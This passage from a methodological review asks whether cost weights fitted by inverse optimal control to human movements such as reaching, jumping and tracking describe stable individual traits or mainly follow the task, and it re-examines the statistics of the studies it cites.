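Errors can also create a false trait if they affect all of one person's fits in the same way. Ben's arm is heavier than the model assumes in every task and session, so the error is counted as person variance. Suppose the ratio of true to assumed arm mass varies between people by about 20%. Because the cost squares the force, this adds a variance of about 0.16 to the log weight on force. If this were part of the 0.30 person variance in the invented example, the correlation between tasks would be 0.41 without the error instead of 0.60. Adding tasks and sessions can't remove such an error, so the researcher has to measure mass, strength and noise separately and check how much person variance remains after accounting for them.

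An error that affects everyone equally shifts the overall average without changing how people rank, but it can make people look more alike than they are. For example, if the fitting error barely changes across a range of weights and every search starts from the same weights, the searches may all stop near that starting point. People would then appear to share the same cost weights even if theirs differ.

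### Hierarchical fits

Fitting each person separately wastes information, because the other participants show which weights are plausible. A hierarchical model assumes that individual weights come from a group distribution and estimates both together. In the simplest case, it replaces a person's own estimate $y$ with

$$m+k\,(y-m),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

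where $m$ is the group average, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of true weights between people and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the error variance of that person's estimate. The noisier the data, the closer the estimate moves to the average.

An earlier study, *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, found that pooling data across people and sessions gave the highest retest reliabilities. Katahira and colleagues show that such gains can mislead. They simulated people whose true parameters had a standard deviation of 1 and never changed. Half had estimates with a standard error of 0.5, and the other half 2.0. The retest correlation was 0.41 with separate fits and 0.66 with a hierarchical fit. The hierarchical fit raised the correlation by moving the noisier estimates towards the average, where they had less influence on it. The parameters of the people with those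 estimates remained poorly known. If everyone's estimates are equally noisy, a hierarchical fit shrinks all deviations from the average by the same factor and the correlation doesn't change.

Fitting both sessions in one model creates another problem, because a high estimate in the first session pulls up the estimate for the second, whatever the second session's data. In Katahira and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between such estimates exceeded the correlation between the true parameters. A test for a trait should therefore correlate weights from separate fits, or use the correlation that the model estimates for the group distribution. This group-level correlation measures how stable the true weights are, so it doesn't show how precisely one person's weight was estimated. In Pike and colleagues' study, switching to it raised the average reliability from 0.43 to 0.64.

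A hierarchical model can also split each parameter into these parts directly. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* models each parameter in two sessions as the session's average plus a stable personal part, plus or minus a personal change. For cost weights, the researcher would model their log ratios this way and add the task and person-by-task parts. Rast and Clayson also let the residual variance differ between tasks and between people. That would suit IOC, because reaches to a dot can leave the weights far less certain than reaches to a bar.

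The way the model pools the data can influence whether the weights seem to describe the person or the task. When the data are weak, pulling each person's weights towards the group separately in every task will make everyone look alike, while pulling each person's weights for different tasks towards one another will make the weights look like traits. Researchers can guard against this by fitting both versions and comparing their predictions for new movements.

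### The transfer test

A transfer test compares predicted movements, so two sets of weights that predict the same movements count as equally good. To test Ana's weights, the researcher would:

1. Fit the weights to Ana's reaches for the cup.
2. Use them unchanged to predict how Ana will open a door.
3. Predict the same movements with Ben's weights from the cup task, and with weights fitted to the whole group except Ana.
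4. Fit new weights to half of Ana's door movements and predict the other half, to see how well this list of costs can do at best.

Every prediction should use Ana's body model, so that only the weights differ. The researcher should also simulate the second task beforehand, because the test can't distinguish Ana's weights from the group's if both predict almost the same way of opening a door.

The comparison with the group matters more than the comparison with Ben. The table shows the expected squared error in the log ratio for the invented example, assuming a large group. The last column gives the error after the researcher has used the other participants to estimate how much the new task shifts everyone's log ratio and has corrected for that shift.

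| Weights from the first task | Unchanged | After correcting for the average shift |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Another person's | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| The group's | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| The person's own, moved 40% of the way to the group's | 1.22 | 0.22 |

Ana's own weights give a much smaller error than another person's, partly because the other person's peculiarities add to the error, but only a slightly smaller error than the group's. If the residual variance were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the error from Ana's own unadjusted weights would be 1.50, which is larger than the group's, even though the trait would be just as large. Moving noisy individual weights part of the way to the group average, as a hierarchical fit does, makes the comparison fairer.

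The first column shows whether a cost recovered from one task can predict behaviour in another without adjustment. The shift between tasks causes most of the error in these predictions. The last column shows whether the differences between people persist after everyone's costs have shifted.

Published studies often lack one of the comparisons. Bečanović and colleagues studied two walkers, so they could test one man's weights only against the other's. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a shared set of weights, a set for each person, and a set for each person in each starting posture, but all of them are for the same bar task.

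The study would also benefit from a baseline prediction that uses no costs. Jaffré and colleagues found that simple summaries of behaviour were generally as reliable as their models' fitted parameters, and sometimes slightly more so, although they had expected the models to filter out noise. If Ana reaches for cups 20% faster than average, the simplest guess is that she will also open doors 20% faster than average. If that guess predicts her door-opening as well as her fitted weights do, Ana has a consistent way of moving, but the test gives no reason to describe it as a preference between costs.

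## Evidence that fitted weights belong to the person

Most of the evidence that cost weights belong to the person comes from research on vigour. Someone who is faster than most people both at reaching for cups and at opening doors has high vigour. Much of this research measures only how fast people move, but Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018), in *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, also inferred from each person's pace how costly that person found the passing of time.

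### A cost of time for each person

Thirty-eight young adults stood in front of a large screen and pointed at discs of light by swinging a straight arm sideways from the shoulder, through 5 to 95 degrees, at whatever pace felt comfortable. Each block of 20 swings lasted 75 seconds regardless of pace, so people who moved faster just waited longer for the next disc. Average speeds still ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per second.

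For each person, duration rose with distance in nearly a straight line. On average it was 0.63 seconds plus 0.008 seconds per degree. Berret and colleagues defined vigour as the inverse of the slope, so a vigorous person takes little extra time when the target is farther away. They inferred the cost of time in these steps:

1. Take one distance and the duration that the person chose for it.
2. Using a model of that person's arm, find the least effort that would cover the distance in that time. Effort here means squared torque plus a small amount of squared jerk, which keeps the predicted speeds realistic.
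3. Work out how much effort the person would save by taking slightly longer.
4. Set the cost of the extra time equal to that saving. If the extra time cost less, the person would have moved more slowly, and if it cost more, they would have moved faster.
5. Repeat this for the other distances, which gives the cost of extra time at other durations.
6. Add up these costs to get the total cost of time for a movement of a given duration.

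A simplified version, without friction or the jerk term, shows what determines the result. Let $I$ be the arm's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop turning. Swinging the arm through an angle $A$ in time $T$ takes an effort of at least $12I^2A^2/T^3$, the same formula as in the cup example. The cost of extra time, per second, is then

$$g(T)=\frac{36\,I^2A^2}{T^4}.$$

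For the average participant, with $I$ set to one and angles in radians, this is 1.4 for the shortest swing, which takes 0.67 seconds, and 23 for a 45-degree swing, which takes 0.99 seconds. It peaks at 27 for a 79-degree swing, which takes 1.26 seconds, and then begins to fall. The total cost of time therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Berret and colleagues found the same shape with the full model and described it as

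$$G(T)=\alpha-\frac{\alpha}{1+(T/\delta)^{\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, $\delta$ is the time at which it is halfway up and $\beta$ is its steepness.

If a person's durations lie on the line $T=aA+b$, we can replace $A$ with $(T-b)/a$ and get

$$g(T)=\frac{36\,I^2\,(T-b)^2}{a^2\,T^4}.$$

The only personal quantities in this formula are the arm's inertia and the slope and intercept of the line. Even the S shape follows from the line, because $g$ always peaks at twice the intercept. The fitted cost of time is calculated from a person's pace and an assumption about the arm, so it can't be stronger evidence for a trait than the pace itself.

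Each person's pace was fairly stable. Differences between people made up 72% of the variance in vigour scores, differences between one person's sessions 11%, and differences between blocks within a session 17%. The figure for sessions depends on the 17 of the 38 people who came back on other days. Everyone did the same task, so the 72% includes person-by-task differences. These percentages apply to vigour, not to the fitted costs. Berret and colleagues fitted a single cost of time to each person, so their results don't show whether $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ would have been the same on another day.

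### What arm inertia and boredom explain

People whose arms had more inertia tended to have a higher $\alpha$, and inertia explained 16% of the variation in $\log \alpha$ (p = 0.012). This can happen because the simplified formula contains the square of $I$, so if two people move identically, the one whose arm has more inertia gets a higher cost of time at every duration. The participants with more inertia did not move less vigorously than the others, and a model that measures effort by torque can fit this only with a higher cost of time.

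Berret and colleagues repeated the analysis with squared jerk as the only measure of effort. Jerk depends on the movement alone, so the same swing counts as the same effort for everyone. Inertia now explained a non-significant 7% of the variation (p = 0.12), and they concluded that the original link was mainly a by-product of measuring effort by torque. The recorded durations don't determine which measure is right, because whichever one the observer chooses, the cost of time makes up the difference between the durations that effort alone would predict and those people chose.

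This weakens the case that $\alpha$ is a trait, but not the case that vigour is one. Part of a person's $\alpha$ comes from the arm and from how the observer defines effort, and that part would look like a stable trait. If people judge effort relative to their own arm, as the jerk measure implies, what remains may still be a preference. But 7% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, and with 38 people the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.54, so inertia and the cost of time could be moderately related even under the jerk measure.

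The evidence for a link to a psychological trait comes from a questionnaire on proneness to boredom, with items such as "I am good at waiting patiently". More easily bored people had a steeper cost of time. Boredom scores explained 24% of the variation in $\beta$ (p = 0.002), or 20% when effort was measured by jerk. They also explained 11% of the variation in vigour itself (p = 0.038), while scores on an impulsivity questionnaire explained no significant variation. Berret and colleagues ran about a dozen such regressions, so a p-value of 0.038 could easily arise by chance, but 0.002 would survive a correction for that many tests. The size of the link is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 24% runs from about 4% to 49%.

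However, $\beta$ is an odd measure of impatience. Suppose that duration increases exactly linearly with distance, effort is squared jerk, and one person takes half as long as another over every distance. The faster person's $\alpha$ is then 32 times as high and their $\delta$ half as large, but their $\beta$ is the same, because $\beta$ depends only on the ratio of the line's slope to its intercept. Boredom therefore seems to go more with taking relatively little extra time over long swings than with moving fast at every distance. A researcher could test that directly on the durations, without inferring any cost.

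### Vigour in other movements

If vigour is a trait, people who reach fast should also make other movements fast. Reppert, Rigas and colleagues (2018), in *Movement Vigor as a Traitlike Attribute of Individuality*, measured the peak speeds of the eyes, head and arm relative to the population average. People who moved their heads fast also moved their arms fast, but their eye speed was largely unrelated to either. Labaune, Deroche and colleagues (2020), in *Vigor of reaching, walking, and gazing movements*, compared both arms, walking and eye movements in the same 20 people. Vigour was very similar in the two arms. People who reached faster also tended to walk faster, though this link was weaker. The vigour of their saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes between targets, was unrelated to both. *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement* reports that peak hand speed differed between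 people but didn't depend on which hand they drew with.

In a sample of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the correlation between reaching and walking must have been at least moderate in that group. Finding no correlation for saccades in a sample this small doesn't rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.4.

Saccade vigour may have appeared unrelated to limb vigour because these studies compared saccades made in reaction to a target with limb movements that people started themselves. In *La vigueur des saccades oculaires de différentes natures* (2025), Labaune, Deroche and Berret had 30 people make both reactive and voluntary saccades. Vigour in the two kinds correlated at 0.41 (p = 0.026), which they take to suggest that the vigour of voluntary saccades is also unrelated to that of limb movements. That doesn't follow, because with a correlation of 0.41,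 voluntary saccade vigour could still correlate with reaching vigour at up to 0.91 even if reactive saccade vigour didn't correlate with it at all.

If people had one general dislike of losing time, it should speed up their eyes as well as their limbs. The simplest explanation for the exception is that movements of the head, arms and legs all depend on a person's build and fitness in a way that eye movements don't. Some evidence counts against this. In the study of arm swings, neither arm length nor body mass significantly predicted vigour. *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements*, a study of people moving with a robotic exoskeleton, reports a correlation of only −0.12 between maximum force and usual vigour (p = 0.59). These figures imply a sample of a little over 20 people, so they exclude a strong link but not a moderate one. They make it less likely that vigour is mainly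 a matter of strength, which could otherwise be mistaken for a preference, as it was with Eva and Finn.

Reppert and colleagues also found that fast movers were no less accurate than slow ones. They conclude that vigour reflects a willingness to expend effort, not a willingness to accept errors. But the same result could also arise if people differ in how noisy their muscles are. If scatter grows in proportion to speed, someone with 20% less noise can move 25% faster and be just as accurate. If everyone moved as fast as a common standard of accuracy allowed, people with less noise would move faster, and speed and accuracy would be unrelated across the group.

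In all these comparisons, the researchers measured speed directly and did not fit costs to the different movements. Stable vigour is only indirect evidence for stable cost weights, because a person's body, noise or habits could also keep their pace constant. Pace can also change while the weights stay constant, since people will change pace when a movement becomes harder.

### When a partner changes the pace

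Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026), in *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, tested how vigour responds to harder movements and to other people. Twenty participants moved a cursor by bending one wrist, which was attached to a small robot. They first worked alone, without resistance and then with two levels of it. Resistance slowed them but largely preserved their order from fastest to slowest, with correlations above 0.71 between conditions. A cost of time inferred from the average participant's movements without resistance also predicted how long the average movement took with it. This suggests that one cost can account for different paces, but the prediction was tested only for the group's average, not for individual costs.

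Verdel and colleagues report that differences between people made up 81.2% of the variation in vigour across these conditions. That percentage isn't comparable with the earlier 72%, because they calculated it from sums of squares, so the share attributed to differences between people includes some random error. Twenty people with identical vigour, each measured three times with random error, would give about 32% on average. If each person contributed one score per condition, the intraclass correlation is about 0.73, almost the same as in the earlier study. But the blocks were only minutes apart, so this figure doesn't show stability across days.

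The robots then linked the participants in pairs through a virtual elastic band. The participants knew only that the robot would assist them, and just one of the 20 realised there was a person at the other end. The partners quickly settled on a common pace and pulled on each other very little. Without resistance, they moved faster together than either had alone. On the longest movement, the slower partners were typically 30% faster than before, and the faster partners 20% faster. With resistance, the slower partners still sped up, while the faster ones kept roughly their own pace.

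On average, pairs moved at least about as fast as the faster partners had alone. But differences in speed between pairs depended mainly on the slower partner. The slower partner's vigour predicted the pair's vigour in five of the six conditions, and the faster partner's did so in only one.

Verdel and colleagues explain this with a model in which the pair can't be sure of the slower partner's timing. This uncertainty makes the pull of the band vary, and the cost of that variation builds up during the movement, so finishing sooner reduces it. The model's median error in predicting durations was 29 milliseconds with a soft band and 51 with a stiff one. Assuming that pairs move like the faster partner alone gave errors of 35 and 38 milliseconds, but unlike that assumption, the model also predicts pairs moving faster than either partner. The model uses one effort cost for everyone and one cost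 of time for all the faster partners, so its success isn't evidence about weights fitted to individuals.

After practising in pairs, the participants made another 100 movements alone. The slower partners kept much of their new speed and were no longer significantly slower than the faster ones. Some narrowing was inevitable, because Verdel and colleagues had labelled the partners as slower or faster by their scores in the first block, and chance errors in that block exaggerate the difference. With an intraclass correlation of 0.73, this would account for roughly a quarter of the gap. The rest of the change was probably real, although no comparison group practised alone for as long.

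Vigour before and after the practice still correlated at 0.62 across all 20 people. Verdel and colleagues also argue that the faster partners' ranking by vigour came to match that of their slower partners, because the faster partners' final vigour correlated at 0.73 with their partner's original vigour and at only 0.50 with their own. With ten people in the group, the 95% intervals are 0.19 to 0.93 and −0.19 to 0.86, which overlap too much to support this.

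In the published reviews, one reviewer's main concern was that the study had only ten pairs. The reviewer also pointed out that in more than half of them, the partners' vigour scores differed by less than 0.2, where the average score is 1. With a difference that small, chance could easily decide which partner counts as the slower one. Verdel and colleagues replied that the effects were large and appeared in several conditions. They also switched to statistical tests with weaker assumptions, and the conclusions did not change.

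Another reviewer questioned whether vigour was stable if people could adopt a partner's pace. Verdel and colleagues answered that they meant people's rank in vigour was stable, not their absolute speed. When the same reviewer asked whether slow and fast people differed in their sensitivity to time or to effort, Verdel and colleagues replied that their method can't separate the two because it assumes the effort cost in advance. A person with a high fitted cost of time may therefore be less sensitive to effort than other people, and no more sensitive to time.

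### Several weights for each person

Vigour describes how a person moves with a single number. A few researchers have instead compared several costs with each person's whole movement, but none of the studies below covers several tasks on several days.

In *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method* (2017), Inga, Köpf and colleagues had five people turn a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving track for 90 seconds. They used a maximum-entropy method to fit weights for squared tracking error, squared wheel speed and squared torque. The table sets the weight on torque to one. The last two columns show how well the weights predicted each person's recording, with the error averaged over wheel angle, speed and torque.

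| Person | Weight on tracking error | Weight on wheel speed | Prediction error with own weights | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 0.21 | 0.1282 | 0.1274, with person 3's weights |
| 2 | 14.2 | 0.58 | 0.1624 | 0.1617, with person 4's weights |
| 3 | 24.3 | 0.26 | 0.1411 | 0.1411, with own weights |
| 4 | 14.7 | 0.63 | 0.1899 | 0.1899, with own weights |
| 5 | 22.9 | 0.22 | 0.1473 | 0.1467, with person 3's weights |

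Each person's own weights were fitted to the same recording they were then used to predict, yet they gave the best prediction for only two of the five people. For the other three, another person's weights did very slightly better, which is possible because the fit maximised a likelihood instead of minimising the prediction error. The results suggest two groups more than five individuals. Persons 1, 3 and 5 could exchange weights with almost no increase in error, as could persons 2 and 4, but weights from the other group raised the error by 12 to 41%.

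Inga and colleagues interpret the group that gave tracking error a higher weight as the more skilled one. On that reading, the weights do describe the people, but in terms of ability rather than preference. Everyone did one task once, so the groups might have changed in a second run or with a different track.

*Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, by Gordon, Christou and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment in which four people each stood up from a bench with their feet on a treadmill, first with no risk of slipping and then knowing that the belt might suddenly move. The belt moved half the time in the second condition. The researchers compared the safe movements with those in which a slip was possible but didn't happen, so only the expectation differed. They used a bi-level fit to recover weights for effort, stability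 and the loads on the lower back, hip, knee and ankle.

Weights are reported for three of the four people. If weights belong to the person, each person's weights in the safe condition should be closer to their own weights under threat than to anyone else's. The table gives the straight-line distances between the sets of weights, because several weights are zero and so their logarithms can't be compared.

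| Safe condition | Distance to person 1 under threat | Distance to person 2 under threat | Distance to person 3 under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Person 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Person 3 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Only person 1's weights are closest to their own, and only by 0.006 before rounding. Guessing would also give one correct match out of three on average. Fitting error may account for some of these distances. When Gordon and colleagues tried to recover eight known sets of weights from noise-free simulations, the average distance from the true weights was 0.12 and the largest was 0.37.

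They emphasise that people adapted in different ways. Under threat, persons 2 and 3 gave stability much more weight and person 1 gave it none. If those differences are real, the task's effect on the weights depends on the person. The changes may also reflect beliefs rather than preferences, because the model doesn't include people's expectation of slipping.

*Evidence for subjective values guiding posture and movement coordination* (Hilt, Berret and colleagues, 2016) is the largest of these studies. Thirty people stood in front of a uniform surface just beyond arm's length and touched it wherever they liked. Some leaned forward from the ankles, while others lowered their bodies by bending their knees and hips. Posture varied much less across each person's trials than between people, and it was only weakly related to body height.

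Hilt and colleagues simulated each person's movement under two costs, using that person's body measurements and movement duration, and measured which prediction was closer to the actual movement. They did not fit weights to each person. The first cost combined mechanical energy with joint smoothness, like the mixture in the bar study, and produced an efficient but less stable reach. The second was squared torque, which kept the body better balanced. Twenty-three people's movements were closer to the first prediction and seven people's to the second.

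The same people then repeated the task on a smaller base of support. They could still reach as high if they moved more slowly, so a change in posture was at least partly a choice. Of the 23 who had been closer to the energy-and-smoothness cost, 16 were now closer to the torque cost. Hilt and colleagues also state that the seven who had started closer to the torque cost stayed there. That would put 23 people closer to the torque cost, but elsewhere they count 19, so the number who switched is uncertain.

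A person's style was highly repeatable in one condition, but how closely their movements matched either cost on the normal base did not significantly predict how closely they matched it on the smaller one. This counts against a trait that carries over between tasks, but the measure was crude. On the normal base, the two costs' predictions differed from people's joint angles by about 36 and 43 degrees on average, so being closer to one cost often meant only that it fitted less badly. Costs that fitted better might have revealed a preference that persisted across both conditions.

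## Evidence that fitted weights follow the task or are shared by everyone

Berniker and colleagues ran a more direct transfer test than Hilt and colleagues. They fitted a cost function to each person's behaviour in an easy setting, then used it unchanged to predict how the same person would act when mistakes were heavily penalised.

### Steering past a virtual cliff

Eight young adults held a fixed handle and steered a dot that crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. Pushing or pulling on the handle accelerated the dot up or down as if it weighed 80 kilograms. They earned up to 100 points for finishing on a target line halfway up the screen and lost points in proportion to the square of their distance from it. In the first setting, nothing else acted on the dot. In the second, the line also marked the edge of a cliff, and a force of 65 newtons pulled the dot down whenever it fell below the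 line. The third and fourth settings kept the cliff and added small or large random disturbances. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, so someone with a constant dislike of effort should have traded effort for points at a constant rate.

The cost contained squared position, velocity and force, both during the movement and at its end, plus the squared rate of change of force. Berniker and colleagues set the weight on final position to match the points, so the other six weights measure how much each person minded effort relative to points. For each person, they fitted those six weights and the person's motor noise to the first setting only, then simulated 5,000 trials in each of the other settings. They compared real and simulated trials on four measures: the dot's highest and average positions, and the strongest push in each direction. This gave 32 comparisons per setting across the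 eight people.

| Setting | Highest position, real | Highest position, predicted | Strongest downward push, real | Strongest downward push, predicted | Comparisons that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff | 2.6 cm | 2.6 cm | 7 N | 4 N | 19 of 32 |
| Cliff | 2.6 cm | 3.1 cm | 12 N | 8 N | 25 of 32 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 7.0 cm | 8.9 cm | 50 N | 39 N | 29 of 32 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 10.0 cm | 11.7 cm | 59 N | 52 N | 27 of 32 |

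The fitted costs predicted the main trends: once there were disturbances, people stayed well away from the cliff and pushed much harder. This is weak evidence for the particular weights, because many others would probably have predicted the same trends. Anyone who wants points and dislikes effort has a reason to stay away from a cliff they might be knocked over.

The failed comparisons are just as hard to interpret. Nineteen of the 32 failed in the setting that had supplied the data, so the cost was inadequate before anyone tried to transfer it. The additional failures near the cliff could mean that people's dislike of effort changed, or that a rough approximation became worse when people used larger forces. The strongest downward pushes rose from about 7 newtons to 59, and weights that suit small forces may not suit large ones if the true cost of effort isn't quadratic. Berniker and colleagues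 concluded that the usual quadratic costs were not good enough to confirm or rule out a constant sense of effort.

Counting failures also makes the predictions look worse than they were, because with 150 to 200 real trials and 5,000 simulated ones, a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations is enough for a comparison to fail. The sizes of the errors are more informative. With disturbances, the simulated people stayed nearly 2 cm farther from the cliff than the real ones at their highest point, and pushed less hard. A fitted weight on force that was too high could produce both errors, since it would penalise hard pushes and rescues from below the cliff too heavily. The predicted downward push was already too weak in the first setting, which fits this explanation.

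Berniker and colleagues didn't test whether one person's weights predicted another person's behaviour, or whether a single set of weights fit the whole group. Even perfect predictions therefore couldn't have shown whether the eight people had different costs or shared one.

### One set of weights for all

Two studies from the same team made that comparison. Both refitted reaches from the bar experiment by Berret and colleagues, using seven candidate costs whose weights could change during a reach.

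*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used two of the participants. For each starting posture, the researchers fitted weights to ten of the first person's reaches, then predicted that person's other ten reaches and 20 reaches by the second person. With weights fixed throughout the reach, the predicted joint angles were off by 10.9 degrees on average for the first person and 11.5 degrees for the second. With separate weights for eight sections of the reach, the errors fell to 7.0 and 8.2 degrees.

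The first person's weights therefore predicted the second person's reaches almost as well as the first person's own new reaches. But the researchers didn't fit weights to the second person, so we can't tell how much a personal fit would have reduced the 8.2-degree error. Using eight sections instead of six reduced the error for the first person's new reaches from 7.7 to 7.0 degrees, but increased it for the second person's from 7.9 to 8.2 degrees. The finer weights may have captured something peculiar to the first person, although a difference this small between two people could easily be chance.

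*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended the comparison to 15 people. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in degrees, for weights fitted at three levels of generality. The last column is the researchers' baseline, which uses fixed weights from the earlier bi-level approach.

| Starting posture | Per person and posture | Per person | One set for everyone | Fixed weights |
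|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Average of the rows | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the five rows above it. The paper's own summary rows give 11.17 degrees for both the personal and the shared weights, but those rows exactly match the result for the fifth posture in the most specific fit, so they are probably a copying error. The reported 27% improvement over the baseline depends on that figure, while the posture results imply about 20%.

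The shared weights still beat the baseline in every posture, but the two fits also differ in their candidate costs, fitting method and whether the weights can change during the reach, so this result doesn't show that people share a cost. Comparing personal with shared weights avoids those differences, and the average errors are practically equal. The researchers take their results as support for a single principle governing everyone's reaching.

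Equal prediction errors don't rule out individual differences, because noisy personal weights may predict no better than the group's. Each personal fit used five reaches, one per posture, while the shared fit used 75. Fitting 50 of each person's 100 reaches and testing on the rest would cut the random error in the personal weights to about a third, making real differences easier to detect.

The large errors that both fits share can also hide individual differences. Suppose the body model and the list of costs cause an error of 12 degrees whatever the weights are, and using the group's weights instead of the person's own adds an independent error of 3 degrees. The total is then

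$$\sqrt{12^2+3^2}\approx 12.4,$$

which is only 0.4 degrees worse. A body model or list of costs that fitted better would make the same 3 degrees much easier to see.

Letting the weights differ between postures reduced the average error from 12.5 to 9.7 degrees, while letting them differ between people barely reduced it. This suggests that the weights follow the task more than the person. However, fitting each posture separately uses five times as many weights, and each set has to match only one kind of reach. The study did not fit one set of weights per posture for everybody. If that fit also reached about 9.7 degrees, posture would explain nearly all of the improvement, whereas a much larger error would mean that people differ in how they respond to the postures.

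The researchers also doubt the original finding that energy contributed most to the cost. They argue that with errors of about 15 degrees, many mixtures of costs fit equally badly. Their own shared weights still give an error of 12.5 degrees, so the same doubt applies to their conclusion that joint acceleration dominates.

### Weights that change during a movement

In the two-person study, dividing the reach into eight sections reduced the error on the first person's new reaches by about a third, so the extra weights captured more than noise. Joint acceleration had the most weight at the start and end of the reach, and the researchers suggest this is because people want to start smoothly and stop precisely.

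A changing weight can also stand in for a constant cost that is missing from the list. Take the person in the two-step example who had equal weights on position and control and an extra cost on the final position. The total cost is

$$x_1^2+x_2^2+u_1^2+u_2^2+x_2^2 = x_1^2+2x_2^2+u_1^2+u_2^2 .$$

An observer who leaves out the final cost but lets the weight on position change will fit this person perfectly, with a weight of 1 at the first step and 2 at the second, and will correctly predict every new repetition. Longer movements can distinguish the two explanations. Over four steps, the person with the final cost behaves as if the weights were 1, 1, 1 and 2, while someone whose weight really doubles halfway has weights of 1, 1, 2 and 2. The bar study had no cost for inaccuracy at the end of the reach, so the late rise in the weight on acceleration may have a similar cause.

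Letting the weights change over time makes more sense when a movement has distinct phases. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, recorded nearly 800 standing jumps by 22 people and analysed the jumps of 21 of them. The jumpers aimed for a mat at 55%, 70% or 85% of their maximum distance. The researchers slid a 0.2-second window along each jump and used the KKT shortcut to fit weights on 17 costs in each window.

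During take-off, most of the weight was on the height of the body's centre of mass and on its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, it shifted to the toes' forward speed, and around landing it shifted to the toes' vertical speed and the body's kinetic energy. When the target jump was longer, the weight on the height of the centre of mass fell and the weight on its relative forward speed rose.

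Physics may account for some of these changes. Once the feet leave the ground, a jumper can still move the legs but can no longer alter the path of the centre of mass, so the movement in flight gives no evidence about how much the jumper cares about that path. The weights also depend on how the researchers scaled the costs. Westermann and colleagues divided each cost by its range during flight. When they instead used its range during take-off, landing or the whole jump, a single cost typically received almost all the weight.

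The same data contain signs of individual style. An algorithm compared the shapes of the jumps' weight curves and found four groups, which the researchers describe as controlled jumps, stiff-legged landings, explosive take-offs and hesitant landings. For 18 of the 21 people, most of the person's jumps fell into one group. So a jumper's weights can change within a fraction of a second and still follow a pattern that distinguishes that person from other jumpers.

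But the algorithm grouped the jumps to each distance separately, so the groups alone don't show that a jumper kept the same style at all three distances. The explosive jumpers also had longer maximum jumps than the other groups, which suggests that strength contributed to their style.

### Standing at a height

Some tasks keep the movement the same and change only what might go wrong. In *Fear and Anxiety Differentially Reweight Control Objectives*, Koosha, Hahne and colleagues asked people in virtual reality to stand still for a minute, either on the ground or on a platform about 20 metres up. They modelled the body as three linked segments, with joints at the ankle, knee and hip. They fixed the weight on keeping the centre of mass in place at one and used a bi-level fit to find the weights on joint velocity and effort. Nine people had complete recordings.

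For one participant, the weight on joint velocity rose from 0.8 on the ground to 1.1 on the platform, while the weight on effort fell from 0.001 to 0.000001. These changes describe someone who accepts more effort in order to move less. The weights of most of the nine participants changed in this direction. For others, both weights fell, or the weight on velocity fell and the weight on effort rose. If these results are right, height changes people's weights, but in different directions for different people. In the earlier section's variance analysis, this would be a large person-by-task component.

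Koosha and colleagues attribute the differences to people's strategies rather than estimation noise because the body dynamics and search settings were the same in both conditions, but estimates can be noisy even when the settings are identical. They fitted only one three-second window in each condition, although each standing recording lasted 60 seconds. Fitting all 20 windows would have shown how much the weights vary while a person stays in the same place. The thousandfold drop in the effort weight also needs this check, because the data would barely constrain that weight if effort contributed little to the total cost.

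The researchers also report that fear of heights correlated with a higher weight on joint velocity, and anxiety with a higher weight on effort. These results come from a table of 28 correlations among nine people, with no correction for the number of tests. With nine people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant even before such a correction.

The list of costs did not include the harm a fall would do. Someone who expects a fall from the platform to hurt more than a fall on the ground will stand more cautiously on the platform, even if they dislike being hurt just as much in both places. The fitted weights would then change because the person's expectations had changed.

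### Tracking with a helpful robot

The clearest evidence that one weight can depend on both the task and the person comes from an experiment with repeated measurements in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026). Participants, with their wrists attached to a robot carrying a one-kilogram load, bent the wrist up and down to keep a cursor on a moving target. With the weight on effort fixed at one, the robot continually estimated each person's weight on position error from the last quarter-second of movement and used this estimate to set its level of assistance.

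In the first experiment, ten people tracked the target for a minute and relaxed for a minute, in both orders. The fitted weight rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped to nearly zero when they were passive. This confirms that the method can detect whether someone is taking part. It is weak evidence about preferences, because the screen hid the target during the passive minute and displayed an instruction to relax. The weight described how hard people worked towards the goal assumed in the model, which they did not have during the passive minute.

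Another 20 people did five two-minute trials with the robot's help and no instruction about how much to contribute. Hafs and colleagues report that differences between people made up 74% of the variation in the fitted weight. Random error inflates this percentage, as in the wrist study by Verdel and colleagues, and it would be about 20% even if the 20 people were identical. With one value per person per trial, 74% corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, which is still substantial. Short breaks separated the trials, so the result shows consistency within an experiment, not over weeks.

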